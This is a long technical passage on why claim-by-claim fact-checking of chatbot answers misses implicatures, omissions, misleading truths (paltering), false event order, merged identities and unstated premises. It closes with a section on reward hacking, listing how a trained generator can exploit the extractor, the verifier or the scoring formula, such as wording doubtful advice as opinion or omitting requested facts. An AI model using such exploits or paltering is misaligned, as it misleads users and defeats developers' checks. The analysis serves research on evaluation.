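Anyone who compares a claim with its source sentence can see when a hedge is missing. The problem with sentence (2) of the answer about drug D, "Some patients in the larger trial stopped treatment early", is harder to see. Claim (c) repeats the sentence almost word for word, but most readers will also conclude that other patients completed the treatment, which neither the sentence nor the claim states.

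### Grice's account

Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, explained how speakers convey more than their words state. Conversation is normally a joint effort, so listeners expect speakers to follow a few *maxims*:

- Quantity: give as much information as the conversation requires, and no more.
- Quality: do not say what you believe to be false or lack adequate evidence for.
- Relation: be relevant.
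- Manner: be clear, brief and orderly.

An *implicature* is something a speaker conveys without stating it. Listeners work it out by assuming that the speaker is following Grice's maxims of conversation. In one of his examples, a driver has run out of petrol and a passer-by mentions a garage round the corner. The remark would be irrelevant if the passer-by thought the garage was closed, so the driver infers that it is probably open.

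Readers infer "not all" from "some" because of the maxim of quantity. A writer who knew that every patient had stopped would normally write "all", which is just as short and more informative. This inference assumes that the speaker is cooperative and knows the facts, as Jeretič, Warstadt and colleagues (2020) point out in *Are Natural Language Inference Models IMPPRESsive?* If the chatbot had read only part of the trial report, it might have no basis for "not all".

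A speaker can cancel an implicature, but not stated content, without contradiction. For example, a speaker can consistently say "Some patients stopped treatment early. In fact, all of them did", but not "Some patients stopped treatment early. In fact, none did." "Some patients stopped treatment early" therefore states that at least one patient did, but only implies that not all did. Grice notes that what a speaker says can be true while the implicature is false.

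Grice also discusses words that carry an implicature as part of their meaning. Someone who says "He is an Englishman; he is, therefore, brave" indicates that bravery follows from being English. In Grice's view, the speaker has not strictly said so, and the sentence would not be strictly false if bravery did not follow. The "so" in sentence (4) about drug D works the same way. An extractor that drops it would keep everything strictly stated in the answer but lose the inference that a rule checker should test.

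### Two formulas for "some"

Let T(x) mean that x was a patient in the larger trial, and S(x) that x stopped treatment early. The literal formula for sentence (2) is

∃x (T(x) ∧ S(x)),

and the enriched formula, which includes the implicature, is

∃x (T(x) ∧ S(x)) ∧ ∃x (T(x) ∧ ¬S(x)).

The added part states that at least one patient did not stop early.

| What happened in the trial | Literal formula | Enriched formula |
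|---|---|---|
| No patient stopped early | False | False |
| Some stopped early and others did not | True | True |
| Every patient stopped early | True | False |

An evidence checker gives the two formulas different verdicts only if every patient stopped early, which is also when the sentence misleads readers. The choice of formula can change a rule checker's result even when both formulas are true. Suppose a rule accepts a trial as evidence if at least one patient did not stop early. A solver can derive from the enriched formula that the larger trial counts. It can't derive this from the literal formula, although most readers would consider the matter settled.

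### Presupposition and omission

A *presupposition* is something a sentence takes for granted. "The company stopped the trial again" presupposes an earlier stop. Jeretič and colleagues distinguish presuppositions from ordinary entailments and implicatures. Presuppositions usually survive negation and questions, so "The company did not stop the trial again" and "Did the company stop the trial again?" both presuppose the earlier stop. They are also hard to deny. "The company stopped the trial again, but it had never stopped it before" sounds contradictory. Readers who had not heard of an earlier stop will often accept it as fact.

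Negation makes presuppositions easy to mistranslate. A model might represent "stopped the trial again" as Earlier ∧ Now and translate "did not stop the trial again" as ¬(Earlier ∧ Now), which is true even if the company never stopped the trial. The faithful translation is Earlier ∧ ¬Now. An extractor can avoid the mistake by listing the earlier stop as a separate claim. This is safer than listing an implicature because the writer cannot easily disown a presupposition.

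The user's question can also contain a false presupposition. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) uses one prompt to list a question's presuppositions and another to label each presupposition true or false. According to its subtitle, weak presupposition checking harms general question answering. A checker that rejects a correct assumption could make an otherwise good answer worse.

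An *omission* misleads the reader by leaving something out, so the text contains nothing for an extractor to extract. For example, an answer about drug D might not mention a third trial that found no effect. Coverage scores can't reveal this gap, because they compare the extracted claims with the same incomplete answer.

Studies of news suggest that this kind of omission is a common way to mislead. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) examined previews of news stories and found that missing background was by far the main source of misleading impressions, even in previews with no explicit falsehood. *Reasoning About the Unsaid* (2025) used a language model to sort the omissions that a detection system had found in 500 English and 500 Chinese articles. This produced eight types, including missing comparisons, consequences and viewpoints.

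Finding an omission requires outside information. The system in *Latent Causal Void* (2026) compares an article with its wider context and states the missing fact in ordinary language, so that a checker can judge it. But every short answer leaves out almost everything, so someone still has to decide which facts it should have included. Diagnosing omissions is also hard for models without more context. In *RCMN* (2026), models could often infer how readers would interpret a message but were much less reliable at identifying how it misled, especially when the cause was missing information.

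### How people respond to misleading truths

*Paltering* is the active use of true statements to create a false impression. It differs from lying because the statements are true, and from pure omission because the speaker says something to influence the listener's beliefs. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) tested its effects in face-to-face negotiations.

Eighty students played the owner of a piece of land worth far more for commercial than for residential use. Each student negotiated with a trained buyer who secretly planned commercial development, and asked the buyer about those plans. Some buyers told the truth, some lied, and others paltered, beginning with "We have only ever developed residential property before". The students then wrote down the lowest price they would accept. After learning the buyer's real plan, they rated the buyer's honesty from 1 to 7.

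| Buyer's answer | Sellers who believed the buyer planned commercial use | Average lowest acceptable price | Honesty rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 92% | $53.6 million | 6.0 |
| Palter | 8% | $46.5 million | 3.0 |
| Lie | 3% | $45.2 million | 2.3 |

None of the differences between paltering and lying in this table were statistically significant. Before the sellers learned the truth, they trusted all three groups of buyers about equally.

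The people who paltered took a milder view of it. In a later online experiment with 98 pairs, buyers told to palter rated their own honesty at 5.0, while the sellers rated it at 2.8. People also judged a palter more harshly if it answered a direct question. Those who imagined paltering in response to a question about a car's engine rated their own ethics at 2.7 out of 7, compared with 3.4 for those who imagined volunteering the same statement. Chatbots mostly answer direct questions, so users may judge their palters just as harshly.

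These experiments involved people who meant to deceive. Users might react differently to a chatbot, which may have produced a misleading answer by accident. The effect on beliefs seems more likely to carry over to chatbots, because it depends on what the listener hears.

Questions about data in other papers by one of the authors, Francesca Gino, later led her co-authors to record who had collected the data for each study. In Many Co-Authors' *Living #49*, three of the other four authors state that Gino did not help collect the data for any of the experiments described here, and the fourth did not know whether she had.

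An evidence checker would approve the buyer's palter, since the company really had developed only residential property. A rule checker might do better if it tested whether the answer settles the question. The company's past projects entail nothing about its current plan, so a solver would find that both kinds of development remained possible. The checker could then warn the seller that the buyer had not answered the question, but it would give the same warning for many honest but incomplete answers.

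### What a checker should judge

If an extractor records only what a text states, true but misleading statements will pass the check. If it also records what the text implies, it will attribute to the author claims that the author can deny and that some readers never inferred.

One reason to judge only assertions is that many implicatures are indeterminate, as Grice observed. In another of his examples, someone asks how a friend is doing in a new job at a bank and hears that he "hasn't been to prison yet". This might imply that the friend is easily tempted, or that his colleagues are treacherous. An extractor would have to choose one, and the checker might then mark the speaker wrong for something the speaker never meant. Judging only assertions also gives authors a standard they can meet by choosing their words carefully, and it lets a company state exactly what its check covers.

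*SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, acknowledges this limit. It treats soundness as a matter of semantics and misleadingness as a matter of pragmatics, the study of how people use language in context. It warns that splitting or formalizing a claim can preserve its truth but lose an implicature. The limit matters less for arithmetic. The survey cites VeriFin, which uses a solver to check financial claims against company filings and accepted none of 600 incorrect claims. The methods it was compared with all accepted some.

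The best argument for judging implied claims is that people act on them. Sellers who heard a palter were willing to accept about $7 million less than those who heard the truth, even though every statement in the palter could have passed a fact-check. Labeling an answer "verified" could make this worse, because users will probably assume the label covers the impression they got from the answer. Training a generator against a checker that judges only assertions would also do nothing to discourage misleading truths.

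A checker that sticks to assertions still has to interpret them. On Grice's account, even identifying what someone has said requires working out whom "he" refers to, when the person spoke and which sense of an ambiguous word applies. Extractors make such decisions whenever they replace "the trial" with "the larger trial of drug D".

Presuppositions belong on the list of claims because the author is committed to them. Implicatures could go on a separate list when nearly all readers would draw them. How reliably readers draw an implicature varies even between single words. *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that "some" reliably suggests "not all", but "warm" suggests "not hot" less strongly. Listing implicatures this way therefore works only if a model can tell which inferences readers will make.

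### How well models recognize implied meaning

Jeretič and colleagues built an early test called IMPPRES, with about 25,500 sentence pairs generated from templates. Its implicature pairs have two sets of labels, one for a strictly logical reader and one for a reader who draws the implicature:

| Premise contains | Hypothesis contains | Logical label | Pragmatic label |
|---|---|---|---|
| some | not all | Neutral | Entailment |
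| some | all | Neutral | Contradiction |
| all | some | Entailment | Contradiction |

After training on MultiNLI, BERT gave answers that fit the pragmatic labels on 55% of pairs with "some" and "all", the logical labels on 36%, and neither on 9%. MultiNLI gave it few examples to learn from. In a sample of 200 MultiNLI pairs, at least two of three experts agreed on only three implicatures and eight presuppositions. BERT also treated "or" and "and" as synonyms, so its success with "some" did not extend to "or".

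This mixed behavior is a problem if a similar model checks an extractor's claims. The model might accept "Not all patients stopped treatment early" as faithful to sentence (2), which doesn't entail it. It might also reject "Some patients stopped" as a claim from "All patients stopped", which does entail it.

*The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding* (Ruis, Khan and colleagues, 2022) tested language models on implicatures that depend on context. In one of its 600 test items, Esther asks Juan to a party on Friday, and Juan replies "I have to work". Models had to decide whether the reply meant yes or no. People averaged 86.2%. Models without instruction training scored between 51% and 61%, where guessing gives 50%. GPT-4 scored 81.8%, and it matched people when it reasoned step by step before answering.

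Newer tests cover more than yes-or-no replies. In *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models*, Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues (2026) collected 271 implicatures and asked models whether each implied statement was true. The human score is the share of statements that raters, on average, found likely.

| Source of the implicature | Items | People | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
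| "Some" in recorded phone calls | 46 | 100% | 100% (Gemma 3 27B) |
| Implied causal links in news articles | 31 | 90% | 94% (Llama 3.3 70B) |
| Short made-up dialogues | 144 | 91% | 81% (GPT-5.4 Thinking) |
| Other remarks in recorded phone calls | 50 | 78% | 60% (Llama 3.3 70B) |

The perfect score for "some" does not clearly show that the models inferred "not all" from it, because two of them also accepted every "not all" statement without seeing the sentence that implied it. A statement such as "Not all places nail them for tax" is plausible on its own. The low scores in the last row may partly reflect caution, since a model that calls only stated content "true" would also score low. That caution would be appropriate in a checker of assertions.

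Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues also added remarks that cancel the implicature. In one recorded call, a speaker mentions living close to a golf course, which suggests that the family golfs there, but then adds that the house is taking up their time. On such calls, people recognized the implicature and then revised it for 72% of items, while the model that performed best overall did so for 40%. An extractor that listed implicatures sentence by sentence would face the same difficulty. After recording "not all patients stopped" from sentence (2), it would have to withdraw that claim if a later sentence reported that all of them did.

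How long a model reasons can change how it interprets "some". In *Entertain, then Cancel*, Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave models sentences such as "Some boys play" and asked whether the speaker believes that not all boys play, varying only how long each model reasoned before answering. In 30 of 40 open models, more reasoning led to a more literal reading of "some", "or" or both. The share of "not all" readings fell by 51 percentage points for Qwen3-32B and by 21 for GPT-5, but rose by nine for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, it rose by 21 points with yes-or-no answers but fell by five when the model had three options.

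Kou and colleagues also interrupted the models' reasoning and made them answer at once. Qwen3-8B chose "not all" 36% of the time with no reasoning, 52% after 128 tokens and 1% when it finished reasoning. It seems to have drawn the everyday inference first and then rejected it as logically invalid. Longer reasoning made the model more literal about this inference, but its accuracy rose by 22 points on presuppositions and by 17.5 points on one set of indirect answers.

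Both readings of "some" are legitimate, so none of these shifts is an error in itself. But a checker that uses several models, or one model with different reasoning settings, could get the literal formula from one run and the enriched formula from another.

### Marking what the extractor inferred

The square brackets that Metropolitansky and Larson use for inferred context offer a partial solution, because they could also hold an implicature:

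> Some [but not all] patients in the larger trial stopped treatment early.

A verifier could judge this claim with and without the words in brackets. If both versions pass, the implicature causes no trouble. If only the version without brackets passes, the checker can report that the statement is true but likely to mislead, which warns the reader without accusing the author of a false statement. To limit disputed additions, the extractor could apply the standard that Claimify uses for ambiguous sentences and add an implicature only if readers would probably agree on it. "Not all" would usually meet that standard, but neither explanation of the banker's record would.

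A solver needs one formula at a time, so the checker has to either include the bracketed words or leave them out. It should leave them out of a premise, so that the formula is no stronger than the English, and include them in a conclusion, so that the formula is no weaker. For example, if an answer concludes that some patients need a lower dose, a reader may infer that others can take the full dose, and proving that at least one patient needs a lower dose doesn't support that inference. This stricter test would reject some conclusions that are literally correct, and the checker could label those "proved as stated, but not as readers may understand it".

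Brackets don't help with omissions, because the text contains no phrase to attach them to. To catch the missing third trial, a checker would have to search for evidence about the user's question as well as about each claim, then judge whether that evidence would change the answer.

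## Meaning carried by several sentences together

Some of a text's meaning depends on how its sentences relate to one another, and a list of separate claims leaves this out. Checking the claims c₁, …, cₙ one at a time treats the text as equivalent to c₁ ∧ … ∧ cₙ, and so as correct if every claim is correct.

Sentence (3) of the answer about drug D, "The company stopped the trial, and the regulator opened an inquiry", is a counterexample. Most readers will probably assume that the company acted first, and some will assume that its decision prompted the inquiry. The extractor returns two claims, (d) and (e). Both remain true if the regulator opened its inquiry months earlier and the company stopped the trial because of it. A solver can't tell the difference either, because ∧ ignores order. A formula for what readers understand needs times:

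∃t₁ ∃t₂ (Stopped(t₁) ∧ Inquiry(t₂) ∧ t₁ < t₂).

Under Grice's maxim of manner, speakers should be orderly, so readers assume that events joined by "and" happened in the order given. The writer can cancel this implication by adding "though not in that order".

None of the 121 works that *SoK* surveys offers a criterion for when splitting a claim preserves its truth. The survey also mentions LoReFact, a 2026 benchmark that separates the factuality of a claim's content from that of its logical structure. Its rationale is that current checkers ignore logical dependencies between facts.

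### True events in a false order

*Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) measured how well checkers detect events presented in a false order. Its test, MontageLie, uses 1,303 source texts, about half television transcripts and half literary works, each with a correct summary. GPT-4o-mini split each summary into a chronological list of events, and software shuffled the list. The model then wrote a new story from the shuffled list, adding one event at a time as if it happened after those already told. In one example, Mike's violence originally comes before his breakup with Amy and her outing with John. The shuffled version makes the outing seem to have provoked the violence.

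The shuffle degree is the share of event pairs that end up in the wrong order:

D = (pairs in the wrong order) / (n(n − 1)/2), for n events.

The share of event pairs in the wrong order is 80–90% at the easy level, 55–65% at medium, 30–40% at hard and 5–15% at extreme. Ten events form 45 pairs, so an extreme version of a ten-event story has only three to six pairs in the wrong order. The model also retold each true and false story with devices such as flashbacks, to test whether evaluators could handle the same events told differently. Two annotators checked 200 of the false stories. At every level, at least 96% had a different meaning from the original, and at least 98% kept the events intact.

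The table gives AUROC, here the chance that an evaluator scores a correct summary above a shuffled one. Guessing yields 50%. SummaC uses an NLI model to judge each sentence, and ROUGE-2 counts the word pairs that two texts share. FActScore ran on GPT-4o-mini.

| Evaluator | Unit it judges | Easy | Medium | Hard | Extreme | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | Claim | 50.9% | 51.1% | 50.2% | 49.7% | 50.5% |
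| SummaC-ZS | Sentence | 51.1% | 51.7% | 52.0% | 51.7% | 51.6% |
| SummaC-Conv | Sentence | 56.5% | 56.0% | 55.2% | 55.7% | 55.9% |
| AlignScore | Sentence | 56.5% | 56.9% | 56.8% | 56.3% | 56.6% |
| ROUGE-2 | Word pair | 54.6% | 54.9% | 54.7% | 54.6% | 54.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | Whole text | 65.8% | 65.8% | 63.1% | 59.2% | 63.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Whole text | 68.8% | 66.4% | 63.2% | 58.6% | 64.2% |

No claim- or sentence-level method reached 57%, and even the best of them, AlignScore, probably did not detect the order. It did about as well when a tenth of the pairs in a story were reversed as when nearly all of them were, and ROUGE-2, which only counts shared two-word sequences, came within two points of it. Both may have picked up small differences in wording from the rewriting. The models that read the whole text did worse as the shuffling became subtler, as expected if they were using the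 order.

GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024, and current models would probably do much better when given the whole text. A better model would help FActScore far less, because the claims FActScore checks don't include the order of events unless the extractor adds it, as in "Amy went out with John after the breakup". Random shuffling also differs from deliberate deception, because someone who wants to mislead would move the one event that changes who is to blame.

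### Scoring the order

*DoveScore*, which Zheng and colleagues propose as a remedy, keeps the list of claims and adds a check of their order. A model first separates events, such as a resignation, from descriptions that have no place in a sequence, such as the fact that octopuses have three hearts. It checks each claim against the source. Then it puts the correct events in order twice, once according to the source and once according to the text. The score is

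α · E · O + (1 − α) · F,

where E is the share of events that are correct, F is the share of descriptions that are correct, and α is the share of events among all the claims. O is 1 minus the shuffle degree between the two orders.

Suppose a text contains four events and one description, each correct on its own. FActScore gives it 100% whatever order the events are in. Swapping two neighboring events puts one of the six pairs out of order, so O is 5/6 and DoveScore falls to about 87%. Reversing all four events makes O zero and lowers DoveScore to 20%.

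With GPT-4o-mini, DoveScore averaged 65.3% on MontageLie, almost 15 points above FActScore. But it was only one point above the same model reading the whole text, and slightly below it at the extreme level (57.9% against 58.6%). The order check therefore recovers roughly what the splitting lost. The check may still be worth using because it can show which events are out of order.

Sorting is probably the weakest part. To save computation, one prompt reorders the entire list instead of comparing events two at a time, and Zheng and colleagues single out this component for further work. Some texts also don't specify an order, and a model may supply one anyway. *EvOrderBench* (2026) tests this with video frames. In cases where they correctly judged that the frames established only one of two actions, five of six instruction-tuned models still put the two in order at least 68.6% of the time. If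 models treat text the same way, a sorter could penalize an answer for an order it never stated.

DoveScore also gives every pair the same weight, so reversing a cause and its effect lowers the score no more than swapping two unrelated events. Even the correct order does not show that one event caused another. Suppose the company did stop the trial before the regulator opened its inquiry, but the inquiry was about the company's accounts. A text that says the inquiry happened because the trial was stopped would put the events in the right order but give the wrong cause.

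### True facts about different people

Claims can also be true separately but false together because they are about different people. Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, give the example of a Llama model's biography of Dick Hanley, which said he was born in 1936 and died in 1970. Wikipedia has a swimmer named Dick Hanley who was born in 1936 and an American football figure of the same name who died in 1970. Each claim has support, so the biography gets a FActScore of 100%.

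In logical terms, splitting the text turns a statement about one person into statements about possibly different people:

∃x (Born1936(x) ∧ Died1970(x)) becomes ∃x Born1936(x) ∧ ∃x Died1970(x).

The first formula entails the second, but not vice versa. The problem arises with descriptions as well as names. If an answer about drug D said that "the trial" enrolled 4,000 patients and found no serious side effects, the enrollment figure might be true only of the larger of two trials and the safety finding only of the smaller.

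To see how often models merge people, Chiang and Lee collected 500 names that several people on Wikipedia share, 4.6 on average. They gave models five retrieved passages about each name and asked for a biography. Their score, *D-FActScore*, groups the claims that a reader would take to be about one person, finds the Wikipedia page that best fits each group, and accepts only support from that page. Human annotators applied it to 100 biographies from each of three models:

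| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore | Separate people a reader would notice, per text | People the facts came from, per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3% | 92.1% | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Tulu-v2-13b | 91.9% | 83.2% | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Llama-13b-chat | 94.8% | 78.4% | 1.0 | 1.7 |

Llama had a higher FActScore than Tulu but a lower D-FActScore. Chiang and Lee explain that Llama was good at copying sentences from the passages, which keeps each fact accurate, but bad at telling the people apart. ChatGPT usually wrote a separate biography for each person. All three models are old, and newer ones may mix people up less often.

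An automatic version that uses GPT-3.5 to form the groups ranked the models in the same order as the annotators did, but was more lenient. The gap between Llama's two scores was 8.9 points, compared with the annotators' 16.4. Decontextualization could help too, but only if the extractor adds the same identifying detail to every claim in a group. "Dick Hanley died in 1970" passes the check, but would fail if the extractor changed it to "The swimmer Dick Hanley died in 1970".

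A rule checker could make the error in the merged biography worse. If the translator uses one constant for both men, a solver can validly derive that the swimmer died by the age of 34, which neither Wikipedia page supports.

### Reasons and unstated premises

Chiang and Lee acknowledge that their score misses false reasons. In their example, a sentence says that Tokyo has about 14 million people because Mount Fuji is Japan's highest mountain. Both facts are true, but they are unrelated. The link between two statements, such as cause, contrast or sequence, is called a *discourse relation*. Words such as "because" and "but" mark some of these relations, and readers infer the rest.

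Translating "because" with the arrow → would not help. In standard logic, an "if" statement is true whenever both of its parts are true, so "if Mount Fuji is the highest mountain in Japan, Tokyo has 14 million people" is true. Keeping the whole sentence as one claim would at least let a language model judge the reason. *ElementCheck* (2026) similarly argues for a checker that preserves the factual structure of a long text and adapts the size of its units to the complexity of the claims. But a reason and its conclusion may be in different sentences.

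Sentence (4) about drug D contains an argument: "Your mother has no heart disease, so she can take it safely." Suppose the user's mother also has healthy kidneys. Then claims (f) and (g) are both true under the leaflet, and both will pass a claim-by-claim check. The argument is still bad, because the same reasoning would imply that a patient with kidney disease but no heart disease can take the drug safely.

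To judge the "so", a checker has to recover the premise that the writer left out. One premise always works: "If your mother has no heart disease, she can take drug D safely." It makes the step valid but only restates it, so it gives the checker nothing new to test. A general premise is more useful:

∀x (¬HeartDisease(x) → Safe(x)).

The checker can reject this rule by comparing it with the leaflet, which also requires healthy kidneys. A careless translation of the leaflet would produce the same formula, but here the translation is accurate and the mistake is in the chatbot's argument.

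The writer might instead have known the leaflet's rule and assumed that the mother has no kidney disease. In that case, the missing premise is a fact about her, which the user can confirm or correct. The text doesn't show which premise the writer had in mind, but choosing this one changes the verdict from "relies on a false rule" to "depends on whether she has kidney disease", which is probably more helpful to the user.

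### Checking reasoning step by step

Some systems check each step of an argument instead of each statement. They usually work on a *chain of thought*, the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before its answer. Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe*, did this for mathematics. If a step rewrites an inequality, GPT-4o writes a Lean statement with the old inequality as the premise and the new one as the conclusion. A second model, DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, then makes up to 16 attempts to prove it. Each step ends in one of four states:

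- It needs no check, because it only repeats or summarizes something.
- The translation into Lean failed.
- The prover proved the statement.
- The translation succeeded, but the prover found no proof.

Liu and colleagues obtained 30,809 Lean statements from reasoning on 500 problems, and the prover proved 81.2% of them. This rate excludes every step whose translation into Lean failed. It was lowest for geometry, at 72.3%. When the prover finds no proof, the step may be wrong, GPT-4o may have mistranslated it, or the prover may have needed more attempts.

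Because of this noise, Safe does not reject a solution when a proof fails. A very small neural network reads the sequence of states, without the text, and estimates whether the solution is correct. Safe combines this estimate with the score from a *process reward model*, a model trained to rate reasoning steps directly. The table shows accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition-style problems, when each method picks one of five solutions.

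| Method of choosing | Llama 3.1 8B | DeepSeek-Math 7B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single solution, no choice | 49.1% | 40.8% | 76.9% |
| Most common answer | 50.5% | 39.3% | 78.9% |
| States from the formal check only | 55.1% | 48.2% | 78.9% |
| Best process reward model | 58.1% | 49.7% | 79.8% |
| Safe (both combined) | 60.0% | 52.4% | 80.4% |
| At least one of the five is correct | 70.8% | 62.6% | 87.8% |

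The states contain useful information, since four labels alone raise Llama's accuracy by six points. But adding them to the reward model raises accuracy by at most 2.7 points, and combining two ordinary reward models got Llama to 59.6%, nearly as high. Checking a step also takes roughly four to eight times as many model calls as a process reward model needs. Although the proofs are certain, the final score is an estimate, so a user gets no guarantee about the solution as a whole.

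Mathematical steps state most of what they rely on. Feng, Weir and colleagues (2025), in *VeriCoT*, extended step-level checking to ordinary prose, where unstated premises are common. Several of the authors work at AWS. Their system goes through the reasoning in order:

1. A model translates the next step into a formula, adding new symbols if the existing ones are not enough.
2. A solver checks whether the formula contradicts or follows from what the system has already accepted.
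3. If it does neither, a model proposes premises from the question, the source document or common sense.
4. The solver discards premises that contradict the accepted formulas and checks whether the step follows from the rest.

A step fails if the system can't translate it, if it contradicts something, or if the system can't find a suitable premise. In one example, a boy named Charlie was born in 2005, and the step is that he is at most 18 in 2023. The system supplies the premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus the birth year, and the step follows.

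The example also shows how easily people misjudge a formula. Feng and colleagues write that if the step had put Charlie's age at 15 or younger, the premise would contradict it. But the premise only sets an upper limit of 18, so it is consistent with an age of 15 or younger. The solver would find that the step neither contradicts the premise nor follows from it, and the system would look for another premise to support the step.

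In the tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the reasoning, the formulas and the premises. Reasoning passed only if every step did.

| Questions | Passed with supplied premises | Passed without them | Correct answers among those that passed | Correct answers overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule puzzles (ProofWriter) | 45.2% | 3.3% | 94.1% | 75.8% |
| Biomedicine (BioASQ) | 25.3% | 2.9% | 84.3% | 81.4% |
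| Tax law (SARA) | 15.2% | 0.6% | 87.0% | 80.0% |

Almost no reasoning passed without extra premises, even on the puzzles. The pass rate can be low even when most steps pass. If a piece of reasoning had five steps and each passed independently 76% of the time, the whole piece would pass only about 25% of the time. On the rule puzzles, passing was a good sign that the answer was correct, but on the biomedical questions it raised the chance of a correct answer by only three percentage points.

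The result depends on the supplied premises being true. A language model judged 83.9% of the common-sense premises for tax law acceptable. For sentence (4), a model might add "The user's mother has no kidney disease" because most people don't have it, and the solver would then prove the advice. This is close to inventing an axiom to complete a proof, except that VeriCoT lists its premises in English and can have a second model review them.

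Feng and colleagues also gave the model the errors and had it revise its reasoning. The pass rate rose by 14.9 points on the puzzles, 8.1 on biomedicine and 10.0 on tax law. Accuracy changed much less, falling by 1.7 points on the puzzles and rising by 0.6 on biomedicine and 1.4 on tax law. Most of the revisions therefore made the reasoning easier to verify without making the answer more accurate.

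### Claim graphs and probabilistic links

Another approach keeps the list of claims and records the links between them in a graph. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) draws an arrow from each claim to the claims that rely on it. When the system filters out doubtful claims, it uses the arrows to avoid leaving a conclusion without its support. For the answer about drug D, an arrow would run from claim (f), about the mother's heart, to claim (g), the advice. If the system filtered out (f), it would remove (g) too, whereas an ordinary filter might keep it.

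An arrow shows that one claim relies on another, but the reliance may be mistaken. GPT-4o draws the graph, and according to the study, its validity cannot be rigorously enforced. *Conformalized Safe Feasible Sets in Uncertain Decision Systems* (2026) gives the instruction "Keep dependencies even if the reasoning is wrong." One of its examples wrongly factors x² + 2x + 15 as (x + 3)(x − 5), and the desired graph still includes an arrow for that step. Similar prompts in *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) and *Inference-Time Conformal Reasoning with Valid Factuality Control for Large Language Models* (2026) also have the model include implicit links, which could catch an argument with no "so" in it. But if claim (f) is true, none of these graphs would show that the leaflet also mentions kidneys.

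Adding a confidence score to each link between steps does not necessarily fix this. In *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (2026), a model scores its confidence that a step uses an earlier one and leaves out links below 0.3. A bad argument that openly states its premise would still score 1.0.

*FactReasoner* (Marinescu, Bhattacharjya and colleagues, 2025) estimates the probability that each claim is true. Each claim starts at 50%, and each retrieved passage starts at a high value such as 99%. A language model estimates how likely a passage is to entail or contradict a claim, and an algorithm combines the estimates. In the paper's example, one passage supports a claim with a probability of 80% and another contradicts it with a probability of 90%, which lowers the claim's probability to 32%. Adding a third passage that contradicts the second raises the claim's probability to 59%.

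On 157 biographies with human labels, FactReasoner had an F1 score of 0.83 with Llama 3.1 70B, versus 0.73 for FActScore's method. It scored 0.71 when each claim was compared only with the passages retrieved for it. The gain came from comparing every claim with every passage, and adding links between passages made no difference. Marinescu and colleagues describe its performance on four sets of answers without human labels as comparable to that of other methods.

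FactReasoner handles conflicting evidence well, but none of its links connect one claim to another. It would probably mark both halves of the Dick Hanley biography as supported, because each has a passage that backs it. Adding entailment and contradiction links between claims would not be enough either, because "The company stopped the trial" neither entails nor contradicts "The regulator opened an inquiry". The same is true of claims (f) and (g) unless a rule connects them.

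A more direct solution is to turn the links themselves into claims. For the answer about drug D, the extractor could add two:

- (h) The company stopped the trial [before the regulator opened the inquiry].
- (i) [Anyone without heart disease can take drug D safely.]

The brackets again mark what the extractor inferred. An evidence checker could look up the dates for claim (h), and a rule checker could compare claim (i) with the leaflet. Deciding which links to add is difficult. Seven claims form 21 pairs, and 25 claims form 300, most of which have no connection worth checking. *ArbGraph* (2026), which builds graphs of claims from retrieved evidence, describes how adding too many links introduces spurious relations and adding too few misses important ones. A rule checker can narrow the search by starting from the advice and working backward through the reasons given for it. In this answer,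 the search reaches claim (i) directly, and the order of events in sentence (3) matters only if one of the prescribing rules depends on it.

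## Training a model against a claim-based score

Developers can use a claim checker to train a model as well as to screen its answers. The model writes several answers to a question, the checker scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. A flaw in the checker matters more in training than in screening, because the model has thousands of chances to exploit it. Raising a training score without doing what its designers meant it to measure is called *reward hacking*.

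### Why the score cannot separate some texts

Suppose that a developer scores an answer y to a question x only through its list of claims, C(y). The full reward is

R(x, y) = s(x, C(y)) + h(x, y),

where s is the claim-based score and h stands for any other pressure in training, such as ratings from users. If two answers y₁ and y₂ have the same claims, s is the same for both, and

R(x, y₁) − R(x, y₂) = h(x, y₁) − h(x, y₂).

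When two answers yield the same claims, they get the same claim-based score, so only the other pressure in training decides between them. The extractor from the first section turns "Two trials suggest that drug D may lower blood pressure" into claims (a) and (b). It would presumably extract the same two claims from "Two trials tested the effect of drug D on blood pressure, and the drug lowers it." If users rate the more confident answer higher, training will favor it, however good the verifier is.

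Many training methods also penalize a model for moving far from its original version, π₀. With a penalty of strength β, the ideal trained model π* satisfies

π*(y₁) / π*(y₂) = (π₀(y₁) / π₀(y₂)) · exp((h(x, y₁) − h(x, y₂)) / β)

for any two answers with the same claims. If h is zero, the ratio stays where it started, so training on the claim-based score alone makes the confident version neither more nor less likely relative to the cautious one. If users prefer the confident version by 0.2 points and β is 0.1, it becomes about seven times as likely relative to the cautious one.

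The formula describes a perfect optimum, but real training adjusts a neural network, and rewarding one answer also changes the probability of similar ones. The ratio may therefore drift even without other pressure. If the extractor returns different lists on different runs, the generator learns from the average score. The number of texts that share a list also depends on the extractor. An extractor that always keeps "may" distinguishes the two sentences about drug D, but it might still miss a change in the order of events.

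### Exploiting the extractor, the verifier or the formula

A generator can gain points without improving its answers in several ways, and each needs a different repair:

- *Exploiting the extractor* means writing so that the list of claims looks better than the text. For example, VeriScore skips opinions and advice, so a doubtful recommendation costs nothing if the model words it as an opinion.
- *Exploiting the verifier* means making claims that it wrongly approves, such as a false statement about someone whose namesake fits the description.
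- *Exploiting the formula* means raising the score even though every claim and every verdict is correct.

Factual precision illustrates the last problem. Suppose that 14 of an answer's 20 claims have support, a precision of 70%. Adding a claim with a 65% chance of support lowers the expected precision, so the generator gets a higher expected score by leaving it out, even if the user asked for that fact. Better search or more careful extraction would not remove this incentive.

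### Training on VeriScore's verdicts
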